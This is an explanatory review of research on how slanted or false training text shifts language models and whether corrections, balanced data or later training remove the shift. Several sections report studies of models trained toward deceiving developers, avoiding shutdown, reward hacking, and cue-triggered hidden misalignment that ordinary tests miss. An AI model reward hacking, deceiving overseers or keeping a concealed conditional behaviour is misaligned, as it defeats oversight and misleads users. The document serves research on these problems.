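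Each model then answered 12 prompts about the fires, most of which didn't mention arson. Across the three seeds, 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on false posts included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts, 1 of 36 after neutral text, and none from the starting model. Rewriting the posts therefore removed 80% of the shift and replacing them with neutral text removed 93%, a difference of only two answers.

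Unlike neutral text, corrected posts made the models more likely to give a figure for the charges, and the figure was often wrong. Models trained on corrected posts gave an incorrect figure in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 after false posts and 2 after neutral text. For instance, when asked for a short news brief, two of the three models trained on corrected posts gave the figure as 14 instead of 24. Text for the other side of a political question could likewise make a model more likely to comment on the question, even if it cancelled the slant.

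Tian and Rizoiu then tested the two errors in the posts separately, the inflated number and the change from "charged" to "arrested for arson". With both errors present, the models made the arrest claim in 8 of 12 answers. Correcting only the number lowered this to 7, while correcting only the wording lowered it to zero. The models had learned the story about arsonists separately from the figure of 183, and often attached another number to it. The causal story is therefore the important part to correct, since a writer can give accurate traffic figures and still blame the wrong people for the traffic.

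### True and false statements in known proportions

Attaching a correction to a false claim differs from balancing data across documents, where separate texts state the truth. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested balance across documents by varying the proportion of false text. For 52 facts, such as the name of the fastest land animal, they paired the correct answer with a plausible wrong one ("cheetah" with "tiger"). They used these pairs to produce text in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on datasets in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text was false.

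The sets contained only true and false versions of the chosen facts, with no neutral filler. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer and the average preference of the 3-billion-parameter model, measured as the log-odds of the first word of the true answer over the first word of the false one. A positive number means the model favours the true answer. The last column gives the value for a model that exactly matches the proportions in its training text.

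| False text in the set | False answers, all models | Average preference, 3B model | Preference if frequencies matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The abstract reports over 55% for all sets that were at least 50% false, but the detailed results show 27–33% for the half-false sets. Typically, 25–35% of the models' answers matched neither version.

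Replacing half of the false text with true text thus roughly halved the number of false answers. This is consistent with frequency matching, but the study doesn't specify whether the half-false set contained both versions of every fact or only the false version of some facts and only the true version of others. In the second case, the true text wouldn't contradict any of the false text. If facts with only true text ended at a preference of +4.3, splitting the set by fact would give averages of −1.5 at 50% false text and +3.1 at 10%, close to the published values, but −6.1 at 90%, which fits less well. The results therefore can't establish how much of the false text's effect opposing text removes.

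Churina and colleagues emphasise that the models changed abruptly, preferring one answer to a question for a long stretch of training and then quickly switching to the other. With entirely false text, the change became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The change looks more abrupt partly because they recorded only which answer the model preferred, which exaggerates small changes when the two answers are almost equally preferred. The underlying average preference, which is negative when a model favours the false answers, did fall fast in the entirely false run, from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, and then more slowly to −7.3. In the half-false run it was only −0.6 halfway through training and −1.5 at the end, so a test at the halfway point would have shown less than half of the final preference for the false answers.

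The proportions of true and false statements are clear in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capital cities. Their training set contained 465 true statements about each country's capital. In each run, they added either 500 or 1,000 false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", for each of 11 countries. With 500 added, 52% of the statements about each of these countries were false, and two small Qwen models rated the false capital as more probable than the true one in 18 of 33 combinations of country and run. With 1,000 added, 68% were false, and the models rated the false capital as more probable in all 33.

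In the smaller model, the log-odds of the false capital over the true one, averaged per token, rose from between −16 and −18 to between −0.15 and +0.30. Matching the frequencies in the training data would put them at about +0.07. The model had been nearly certain of the true capital, and training on a nearly equal number of true statements still left it with almost no preference. On a political question, a similar result would suit someone building an even-handed adviser, but not someone who wanted the model to keep its original answer.

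### Answers and the decisions that depend on them

The models' direct answers did not reliably predict how they would use the same facts in a game. In the game, which Tian and Rizoiu built, a model says whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses seven such answers to pick one of eight city cards. Eight models trained with 1,000 false statements per country preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. But in the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for these models than for models trained on true statements.

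The reverse also occurred. With 500 false statements, some facts still passed the direct test, but the smaller model's game decisions about those facts shifted towards the false capital about as much as they did for facts that failed. Similarly, an attitude test with only the question "Do you support the charge?" could miss a change in how the model would spend the city's transport budget.

Tian and Rizoiu also did one run per model with 1,000 false statements per country and no true statements. This comes close to the comparison needed to test counter-content, because it shows the effect of the false statements alone. Switches from the true to the false capital exceeded normal variation between models by 4.2 points in the smaller model and 1.5 in the larger. In the runs that kept the true statements, the excess was 8.9 and 3.1 points. One run per model is too few to conclude that the true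 statements increased the switching, but there is no sign that they reduced it.

### True statements that come later

True statements can also be introduced after the false ones instead of being mixed with them. Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on 1,000 false and 465 true statements per country and trained them further, either on true statements about the same countries or on neutral geography about other countries. The models preferred the correct capital in 163 of 165 comparisons after the true statements, but in only 14 after the neutral text. The neutral text thus left the false belief almost intact, even though it did nothing to support it.

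Although the repaired models gave 163 correct answers, they favoured the truth less strongly than models that had received the same later training but had never learned the falsehoods. Their log-odds in favour of the truth were 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the other models. When instructed to use the false capital, the repaired models complied on 125 of 165 boards and the others on 72. Huang and colleagues found a similar lingering effect in models that had returned to their baseline and then shifted again more quickly.

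In a separate study, the first stage of training replaced all the true statements with false ones. Later training on the truth restored 96.4% to 100% of the direct answers, but accuracy in the game averaged 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models with the same later training but no earlier falsehoods scored 88.4%. Accuracy was lower even on questions whose answer was the same whether the model believed in the true or the false capital, so the models had not simply returned to the false belief.

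This result comes from three runs of a single small model. In the study that kept the true statements in the first stage, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, and the differences from the control models went in both directions. The two studies also differed in other ways, so they can't show that keeping the true statements prevented the damage. They are still a reason to test a repaired model on tasks that use the fact as well as on the fact itself.

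### Prior belief and model size

How far a falsehood moves a model could also depend on what the model had already learned. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this in Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researcher trained each model on one of three sets of machine-written documents, which gave wrong instructions for baking cakes, announced a new dwarf planet, or claimed that arithmetic results depend on where you are. An internal probe then estimated how strongly the model represented each claim as true. The table adds the shift in log-odds, calculated from the published averages.

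| Claim and model size | Belief before | Belief after | Shift in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 | 0.47 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 53 | 2.4 |
| Arithmetic, 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 54 | 3.2 |
| Arithmetic, 3B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 | 0.99 | 5 | 1.8 |

Belief in the claims that already seemed likely changed least in percentage points. Much of this is a ceiling effect, since a belief of 0.94 can't rise by 50 points. The tendency is weaker in log-odds but goes in the same direction, which would be consistent with unexpected text having a stronger effect. The number of documents also differed between claims, from 40,000 for cakes to 80,000 for arithmetic, so prior belief wasn't the only thing that varied.

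Prior belief also mattered for related statements, such as whether schools had updated their science lessons after the planet's discovery. Belief in statements that should become more likely rose most if it had started low, and belief in their opposites fell most if it had started high. The researcher concludes that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable. Measurement error alone can create this pattern, because an unusually low first reading tends to be followed by a higher one. But unrelated control statements showed no systematic trend, so error probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

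The change stayed closer to the trained claim in the larger model. After training on the documents about cakes, related beliefs rose by 27 points in the 3B model but fell by 2 in the 8B model. The arithmetic documents were an exception, raising related beliefs by 16 points in the larger model and 10 in the smaller. The 3B model also changed more on unrelated statements. If attitudes behave similarly, opposing text about the driving charge might correct a larger model's answers about the charge without changing its views on related policies. That would be a problem only if the effects of the original one-sided text had spread further than those of the correction.

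The researcher also trained models on neutral and truthful data, but never mixed it with the false documents. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. It narrowed to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents, and stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on travel-booking dialogues and ordinary assistant conversations. Training on correct mathematics problems also narrowed it, to 0.75, so a narrower gap isn't a reliable sign that a model has learned falsehoods.

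### What this implies for writing counter-content

The end of an essay is a poor place for a correction. If an essay in the training set says that the charge halved traffic, these results favour changing that sentence to "Traffic fell by 6% after the charge, not by half" over adding a notice that the essay is inaccurate. If the essay has to stay as written, the correction should at least name the subject and the specific error.

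Opinions have no exact equivalent of a negated fact, but the closest is probably a sentence that takes the other position in its own words, such as "The charge takes a day's bus fare from people who have no bus". "It is wrong to say that the charge is fair" contains a negation, but it repeats the original framing and gives no reason against the charge. Opposing essays should also address the story that makes the one-sided essays persuasive. If the one-sided essays blame selfish drivers for the city's dirty air, opposing essays that dispute only the pollution figures would leave that blame unchallenged.

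The right ratio of texts for and against a view depends on how strongly the model leaned toward that view before training. If a model's attitudes match the frequency of views in its training data, preserving a 95% lean would take 19 supporting texts for every opposing one.

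## Pretraining experiments with favourable and unfavourable text

Most of the experiments so far trained a finished model on additional text. A model can also acquire a slant during pretraining, its original training on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web.

Slanted text is mixed with much more text on the same subject in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Suppose 1,000 essays in favour of the city's driving charge are added to a corpus that already holds 50,000 texts on road pricing, half of them on each side. The share in favour rises from 50% to 51%, so frequency matching predicts almost no attitude shift. In a fine-tuning set, the same essays could be the only text on the subject. Anyone who adds text for one side during pretraining is changing a mixture that already contains both sides, usually in unknown proportions.

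After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which usually means fine-tuning it on example conversations and then rewarding better answers over worse ones. A slant from pretraining matters to users only if it persists through post-training.

### Stories about AI that behaves well or badly

The web holds many stories about machines that deceive or kill people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents, a second stage called midtraining. The researchers changed the text about AI in three ways:

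- Filtering. A word list caught documents that named an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a technical AI term, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and random documents from the remainder took their place. The list also caught neutral news and technical articles, so this removes a subject rather than one side of it.
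- Negative documents. The researchers added 5.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the total, of machine-written articles, papers and stories in which an AI takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.
- Positive documents. These match the negative ones in quantity and format, but the AI takes the aligned action.

The researchers scored the models on 4,174 questions that another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote based on texts about AI safety. Each question offers two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. A model's score is how often it picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight prompt formats that include both orders of the options. The added documents cover the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503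 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to other situations.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Negative documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
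| Negative documents added after midtraining | 74% | 68% |
| Positive documents added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Positive documents added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
| Positive documents added after midtraining | 1% | 1% |

Documents added late in training had more effect, even though the late runs used only 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth as many as the full runs. In the runs after midtraining, the added documents made up half of the text instead of 1%, so other text diluted their effect much less.

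The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret because a model that always picks the first option scores 50%, and the unfiltered model was the most influenced by option order. Part of the gap between it and the filtered model may therefore be due to confusion rather than a more negative view of AI. Confusion alone can't explain a fall to 9% or a rise to 74%. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, because each cost about $35,000.

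Frequency matching predicts these results poorly. If the original corpus is treated as a collection of choices by AIs, 45% of them misaligned, positive documents would have to outnumber those choices by nearly four to one to lower the share to 9%. Adding the same number of negative documents instead should then raise it to 89%, but they raised it only to 51%. A story isn't an answer to a multiple-choice question, so the 89% is only a rough guide, but the gap is too large to ignore.

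Targeted positive documents worked far better than fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. Tice and colleagues accept that this may be mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test questions much more closely. Many of the targeted documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn a bad behaviour from documents that warn against it, but that evidently didn't happen here.

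### No model read both sets

No model was trained on both the negative and the positive documents, so the study shows two opposite effects but does not test whether they cancel.

The closest comparison uses the AI text already on the web. The researchers added the positive documents to both the unfiltered and the filtered corpus, so comparing the two shows how much the web's AI text still raised the score when positive documents were present.

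| Article questions | AI text filtered out | AI text left in | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No positive documents | 30.9% | 44.7% | 13.8 | 0.59 |
| Positive documents throughout | 4.2% | 9.2% | 5.0 | 0.84 |

The positive documents removed 64% of the web text's effect in percentage points but none of it in log-odds, where the difference grew. On the textbook questions, they removed 89% in points and about half in log-odds. The positive documents clearly outweighed the web text, but whether they weakened its influence depends on the scale and the questions. The web text isn't purely negative, so this comparison is a poor substitute for a model trained on both sets.

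### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that replaces the test instead of solving the puzzle. In January 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which Hu, Wright and colleagues describe an experiment that they ask readers to treat as preliminary. They applied synthetic document fine-tuning to pretrained models before any post-training, so the slanted text came after the web text.

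One set of documents claims that Anthropic's model Claude always hacks rewards when it can, and the other claims that it never does. Both discuss the behaviour without showing examples of it. The "always" set was larger (149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million), but most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens.

The table gives results for the two most capable models, an internal one labelled XL and a version of Claude Haiku. Another model checked their answers for reward hacking and their written notes for reasoning about reward.

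| Measure | Before | After "always" documents | After "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets moved reward hacking in opposite directions, but both increased reasoning about reward. The algebra for opposing essays predicts this shared effect. In the XL model, the average rise in such reasoning was 4.3 points, and the part that depended on the side was 2.6 points. Hu, Wright and colleagues think the "never" documents contributed because some of them contain the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. No model was trained on both sets, but a mixture might cancel much of the change in hacking and still increase reasoning about reward.

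The pattern was less consistent in the smaller models. The "always" documents didn't increase hacking in the model labelled L, and the "never" documents didn't reduce it in the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task. After brief training that rewarded only the format of answers, the "always" documents also made Haiku tailor its political answers to a user's stated views more often, and the "never" documents made it do so less often, although this flattery differs from what most people mean by reward hacking.

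### Left and right text in older models

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports the oldest of these experiments and the one closest to ordinary politics. Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa filled in a blank with a word such as "agree" or "oppose", while GPT-2 wrote a reply and a classifier judged its stance. A more recent experiment on state media also adds text by continuing a model's pretraining.

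Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller:

| Source of the added text | Average change in RoBERTa's social score | Average change in its economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
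| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Changes of this size are weak evidence that a model absorbed a political position, because Kamal and colleagues moved Llama 3's economic score by 3.2 points with mathematics problems. The fact that the shifts went in opposite directions, left and right, is better evidence.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more extreme with more text and more training passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed without approaching either end of the scale. The effect of one-sided text seems to have reached a limit here, as it did when Chen and colleagues increased the number of partisan answers tenfold.

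Neither centre corpus mixes left-leaning and right-leaning text, so these experiments don't test balance across documents. The centre Reddit posts are neutral because they came from forums unrelated to politics. The centre news came from outlets that the media-rating site AllSides places in the middle, so it may be balanced within documents at best.

The researchers did combine the two sides, but by pooling the predictions of separately trained partisan models. This raised misinformation detection from 88.6% for the best single partisan model to 90.9%. Pooling balances the models' outputs rather than their training data, and it often improves accuracy regardless of what the models disagree about.

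### Whether the two sides are equally strong

If favourable and unfavourable text had equally strong but opposite effects, equal amounts should roughly cancel. The table compares the shifts in log-odds, where a positive number means more misaligned choices or more reward hacking.

| Experiment | Starting rate | Shift from unfavourable text | Shift from favourable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI, throughout | 45% | +0.24 | −2.08 |
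| Stories about AI, midtraining only | 45% | +0.93 | −2.54 |
| Stories about AI, after midtraining | 45% | +1.23 | −4.49 |
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | +0.71 | −0.31 |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | +0.60 | −0.36 |

The favourable text had the larger effect in one experiment and the unfavourable text in the other. The positive stories about AI had two to nine times the effect of the negative ones, while the documents that described reward hacking as universal had about twice the effect of those that denied it.

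The unequal pull from the earlier algebra explains the second result fairly well. The models rarely hacked rewards at first, so the claim that they always do was the more surprising one. RoBERTa's six-point move to the left also fits, since it started on the conservative side. But the explanation fails for the stories about AI, where a starting rate of 45% gives neither side much of an advantage. Perhaps the rest of the web text helped the positive stories, because it contains much ordinary moral advice against lying and theft, but nobody has tested this.

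If the shifts in log-odds added up, a model given both sets of AI stories throughout training would make the misaligned choice about 11% of the time, far below its starting rate of 45%. An XL model given both sets of reward-hacking documents would hack rewards 6.9% of the time, still above its starting rate of 4.7%. Adding an equal amount of text for the other side would therefore overshoot badly in the first case and remove only about half of the shift in the second.

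### What later training leaves in place

Tice and colleagues post-trained their models identically, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the difference between each model's rate of misaligned choices on the article questions and the unfiltered model's rate. The unfiltered model's rate fell from 44.7% to 34.9%.

| Documents added | Gap before post-training, in points | Gap after post-training, in points |
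|---|---|---|
| Positive, throughout | −35.5 | −21.7 |
| Positive, midtraining only | −38.7 | −10.7 |
| Positive, after midtraining | −43.8 | −19.7 |
| Negative, throughout | +6.1 | −8.0 |
| Negative, midtraining only | +22.5 | +9.7 |
| Negative, after midtraining | +28.8 | +10.8 |

Post-training weakened the effects of both the positive and the negative documents without erasing them. The positive documents kept 61% of their effect when they were present from the start of pretraining, and less than half when they were added late. The negative documents added late kept about two-fifths of theirs. The post-training data didn't directly counter either slant, because its safety examples mostly concern harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI.

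Surprisingly, the model trained on negative documents throughout ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been exposed to more of it. They have no explanation for why this model had already begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still being trained on negative documents at the same rate. Each condition was run only once, so the reversal may be a fluke.

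OpenAI has since tried the method on a larger model, similar to its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI added the documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Positive documents still helped in chat, but they didn't bring broad improvements on tests of scheming (covertly pursuing unauthorised goals). Negative documents reportedly also led to improvements in most settings, so this reversal deserves a proper replication.

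Slants from pretraining also persisted through harmless further training. The models' scores barely changed when Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 1.86 million conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions. But the positive documents did not consistently protect the models against new one-sided data. All four main models showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

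Other work also found that fine-tuning leaves much of the effect of pretraining intact. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning sets of two models and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

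Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. In the open model Olmo 3 7B, strong preferences that survived rewording affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all post-training. Strong preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The researchers conclude that the first kind is harder to remove, because further fine-tuning lowered it by 4.5 points and the second kind by 10.3. But if those are shares of all questions, the fine-tuning removed about two-fifths of each. Neither study covers political opinions, where people put much more effort into changing the model's answers.

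In the reward-hacking experiment, realistic post-training eliminated the rise in attempts to overwrite a test and nearly all of the rise in deception. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Supervised training on example conversations generally removed more of the slant than reinforcement learning did. Hu, Wright and colleagues think this is because the examples come from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already tends to write.

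They also found that a slant can affect later learning even after it has nearly disappeared from a model's answers. Supervised training reduced reasoning about reward to low levels in every model. The researchers then rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

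## Tests for attitude shifts that remain hidden after mixing

A slant that has almost disappeared from a model's answers may come back without further training if someone words the question differently. A model that supports the city's driving charge in 50% of its answers after balanced training may be evenly split on every prompt. Or it may have a conditional shift, agreeing with whichever side the user's writing resembles. A test with equal numbers of prompts written in each side's style would average 50% in either case.

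None of the balancing experiments described so far tested opinions with cues taken from the training data. The best evidence that mixing can hide a shift comes from research on harmful behaviour.

### Harmful data mixed with benign data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then counted misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question with and without a cue that resembled the harmful examples.

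In one experiment, the benign data closely resembled the harmful data. The training set consisted of recipes, and 10%, 20% or 30% of them contained a poisonous ingredient. Every poisonous recipe was for fish or seafood, and every safe recipe was for something else. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, matched the starting model's. When the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea, misaligned answers appeared at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on the three questions with reported figures. These questions didn't ask for recipes, so the cue brought out a general change in behaviour.

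Mixing only partly hid the harmful behaviour in GPT-4.1. According to the main text, no model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any proportion of poisonous recipes, but the detailed results show some from GPT-4.1 even at 10%.

The training sets left out the most obvious counter-content, safe fish recipes. The researchers already had these, because a language model had written a safe and a poisonous version of every dish. Without them, every fish recipe in the training sets was poisonous, and using that connection lowered the model's loss. Adding the safe fish recipes would show whether opposing text removes a conditional shift that neutral text leaves in place.

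In the next experiment, the benign data had a completely different form. Dubiński and colleagues mixed programming answers that contained security flaws with ordinary helpful answers to chat requests, in proportions from 0% to 100%. Their cue was an instruction that made the model format its answer somewhat like code. They trained at least three models for each proportion.

They also tried training on the flawed code alone first, and then on up to 10,000 benign chat answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in both experiments.

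| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions with a code-like cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 chat answers | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

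Adding a small amount of chat data made the models look safe on ordinary questions, but even a large amount did little to reduce the cued misaligned answers. Cutting the flawed code from 90% to 20% of the set removed only 11% of these answers from GPT-4o and 28% from GPT-4.1. For some questions, the rate of cued misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate proportion of flawed code, so adding benign data could increase it. The researchers trained six models at three of the proportions to check that this wasn't noise.

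Other programming-related cues had a similar effect, although telling the model that the user was a programmer had a weaker one. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another developer, and with bad security advice instead of flawed code.

Dubiński and colleagues write in their abstract that mixing produces conditional misalignment. For the flawed code, mixing seems instead to have removed the unconditional misalignment and left much of the conditional misalignment in place. In an earlier experiment that they cite, GPT-4o trained on flawed code alone already gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt resembled code (65%) than when it didn't (20%).

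### Benign data given afterwards

Training on benign data afterwards worked much better than mixing. The remaining 0.41% is roughly ten answers in 2,400, mostly from two of the eight questions. The effect is probably real, because the starting model gave no such answers and the effect persisted when Alpaca was the benign data. But someone who cares about how large a shift is, rather than whether one exists, would call this remedy a success.

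The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because the two experiments used different amounts of benign data. Order could well matter, since Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in pretraining had more effect than those added throughout. The benign answers were also not neutral, because GPT-4.1 wrote them, and training GPT-4.1 on its own answers would tend to restore its original habits.

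Opposing text given afterwards could push the model too far the other way, a risk that benign text doesn't carry. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 essays for the driving charge and then on 1,000 essays against it, frequency matching predicts that a long enough second stage will turn the model against the charge, because that stage contains only one side. The developer would have to stop at the right moment. A second stage with both sides would pull the model towards the middle instead. A developer who wants the original opinions back could train the model on answers it wrote before either stage.

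Even if training stops at the right time, traces of what the model learned earlier might remain, as they did after later training in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on capital cities and in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether opinions would behave the same way

These experiments studied harmful behaviour and benign data. Whether their findings also hold for opinions and counter-content needs a separate test, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results.

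Opposing text could do better because it can share the form of the one-sided text. The flawed code came with requests that looked nothing like the chat data, so the model could tell from the format alone which kind of answer to give. Dubiński and colleagues also had a set of secure answers to the same programming requests, but used it only to train separate control models. If they had mixed the secure answers with the flawed ones, the format would no longer have predicted the flaws. Similarly, if essays for and against the driving charge answer the same questions in the same style, the model has little to use as a cue.

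Real political writing is rarely so well matched. The two sides use different words, cite different people and publish in different places, and a developer can't remove all of these differences without rewriting the text. A starting model also has weaker defaults on matters of opinion than on harmful behaviour. It almost never recommends poison, but it may lean only slightly for or against a driving charge.

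Labelling the one-sided text might not solve the problem either. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on programming requests that described the flawed code as teaching material, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a classroom framing. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. In a related test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a harmful persona together with an instruction explaining the odd behaviour. The persona mostly disappeared without the instruction, but it sometimes returned when they gave the model an instruction with the opposite meaning. A heading such as "This essay presents only one side" could likewise become a cue that brings the slant back.

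### Partisan directions inside a model

If the right cue is hard to guess, a hidden shift might be easier to find by examining the model's internal activity. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) did this by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to be a helpful assistant.

The method starts with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Tam recorded the Instruct model's activity at the eighteenth of its 32 layers, or stages of processing, as it read each tweet, and trained a probe to distinguish Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Given one tweet from each party, the probe gives the Republican tweet the higher score 93.5% of the time. It defines a direction in the space of possible activity, and a text's partisan score is how far the activity it causes lies along that direction:

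partisan score = h · w

Here h is the list of numbers that describes the activity, w is the probe's direction, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive score is on the Republican side.

Tam then gave both models the openings of 84 sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. The base model often continued them in a left-wing or right-wing voice, and its scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. The Instruct model gave balanced overviews, with scores from −0.01 to 0.39. Because the probe was trained on the Instruct model, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

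The last step was steering, which meant changing the models' activity while they wrote. Tam used a second technique to split the activity into thousands of component features, then picked several that responded to particular kinds of tweet, such as attacks on President Biden, and added them to both models' activity. The scores moved by the same amount in both models. The base model's text shifted with them, but the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that the later training left the partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the output.

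The equal movement of the scores is weaker evidence than it sounds. Adding a times some direction d changes the score by:

(h + ad) · w − h · w = a(d · w)

The change in scores does not depend on the model's own activity, h, so it would have been the same in any model, including one with random parameters. The evidence that the two models differ comes from the text they wrote, which Tam compared on 12 prompts.

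The claim about the cut connection also needs qualifying. In an earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) pushed the same Instruct model's activity along the whole partisan direction, and the text changed. A sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance, ended in praise after a push to the left and in "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. At the strongest setting in the later study, the single features moved the score by at most 1.5, compared with 12 for the whole direction. The later study's example texts come only from pushes on single features, so the push may have been too weak to change the Instruct model's text.

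Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. After the removal, the sentence about Medicare for All ended with a conservative criticism, while one about repealing Obamacare kept a left-leaning framing. Developers therefore can't rely on removing one direction to eliminate a model's partisan lean.

A model can keep a representation of partisanship after balanced training without keeping a partisan disposition. It needs some such representation to summarise a Republican speech or notice that a user's draft sounds partisan, and balanced training should not remove those abilities. Steering shows that a model will write partisan text when someone alters its activations, but not that it tends to write such text without steering.

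Almost all of the Instruct model's own scores were on the Republican side, averaging 0.17, although the text was balanced. About two-thirds of that average was a constant that reflected the congressional tweets. The feature that contributed most responded to numbered lists, cited statistics and a formal tone. Five features that corresponded to recognisable partisan talking points were inactive on all 84 prompts. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would have reported a right-wing lean that the answers didn't have.

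Neither study trained a model on one-sided or balanced data, so neither measures a residual shift, but steering could help find one. A researcher could measure how much steering the starting model needs to write an essay in favor of the driving charge, then repeat the measurement after balanced training. If the balanced model needs much less steering, the training has left it closer to that side than its ordinary answers suggest.

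### Rewarding even-handed answers

A developer can reward the model for balanced answers instead of balancing the training text. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, introduces one such method, Political Consistency Training. Its premise is that bias often shows only when answers are compared. For example, a model that criticises Christianity at length but declines to criticise Islam is biased, even though each answer may be defensible alone.

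The evaluation therefore uses 50 pairs of counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model receives identical requests about both members of a pair, including requests to argue that each is good and that each is bad. A judge model scores two things:

- Sentiment consistency is how similar the framing of the two answers is, including emphasis, caveats and the choice of sources.
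- Helpfulness consistency is how fully each answer does what the user asked.

A model could score well on sentiment by being equally evasive about everything, and on helpfulness by enthusiastically arguing for whatever position the user requests, so it needs high scores on both.

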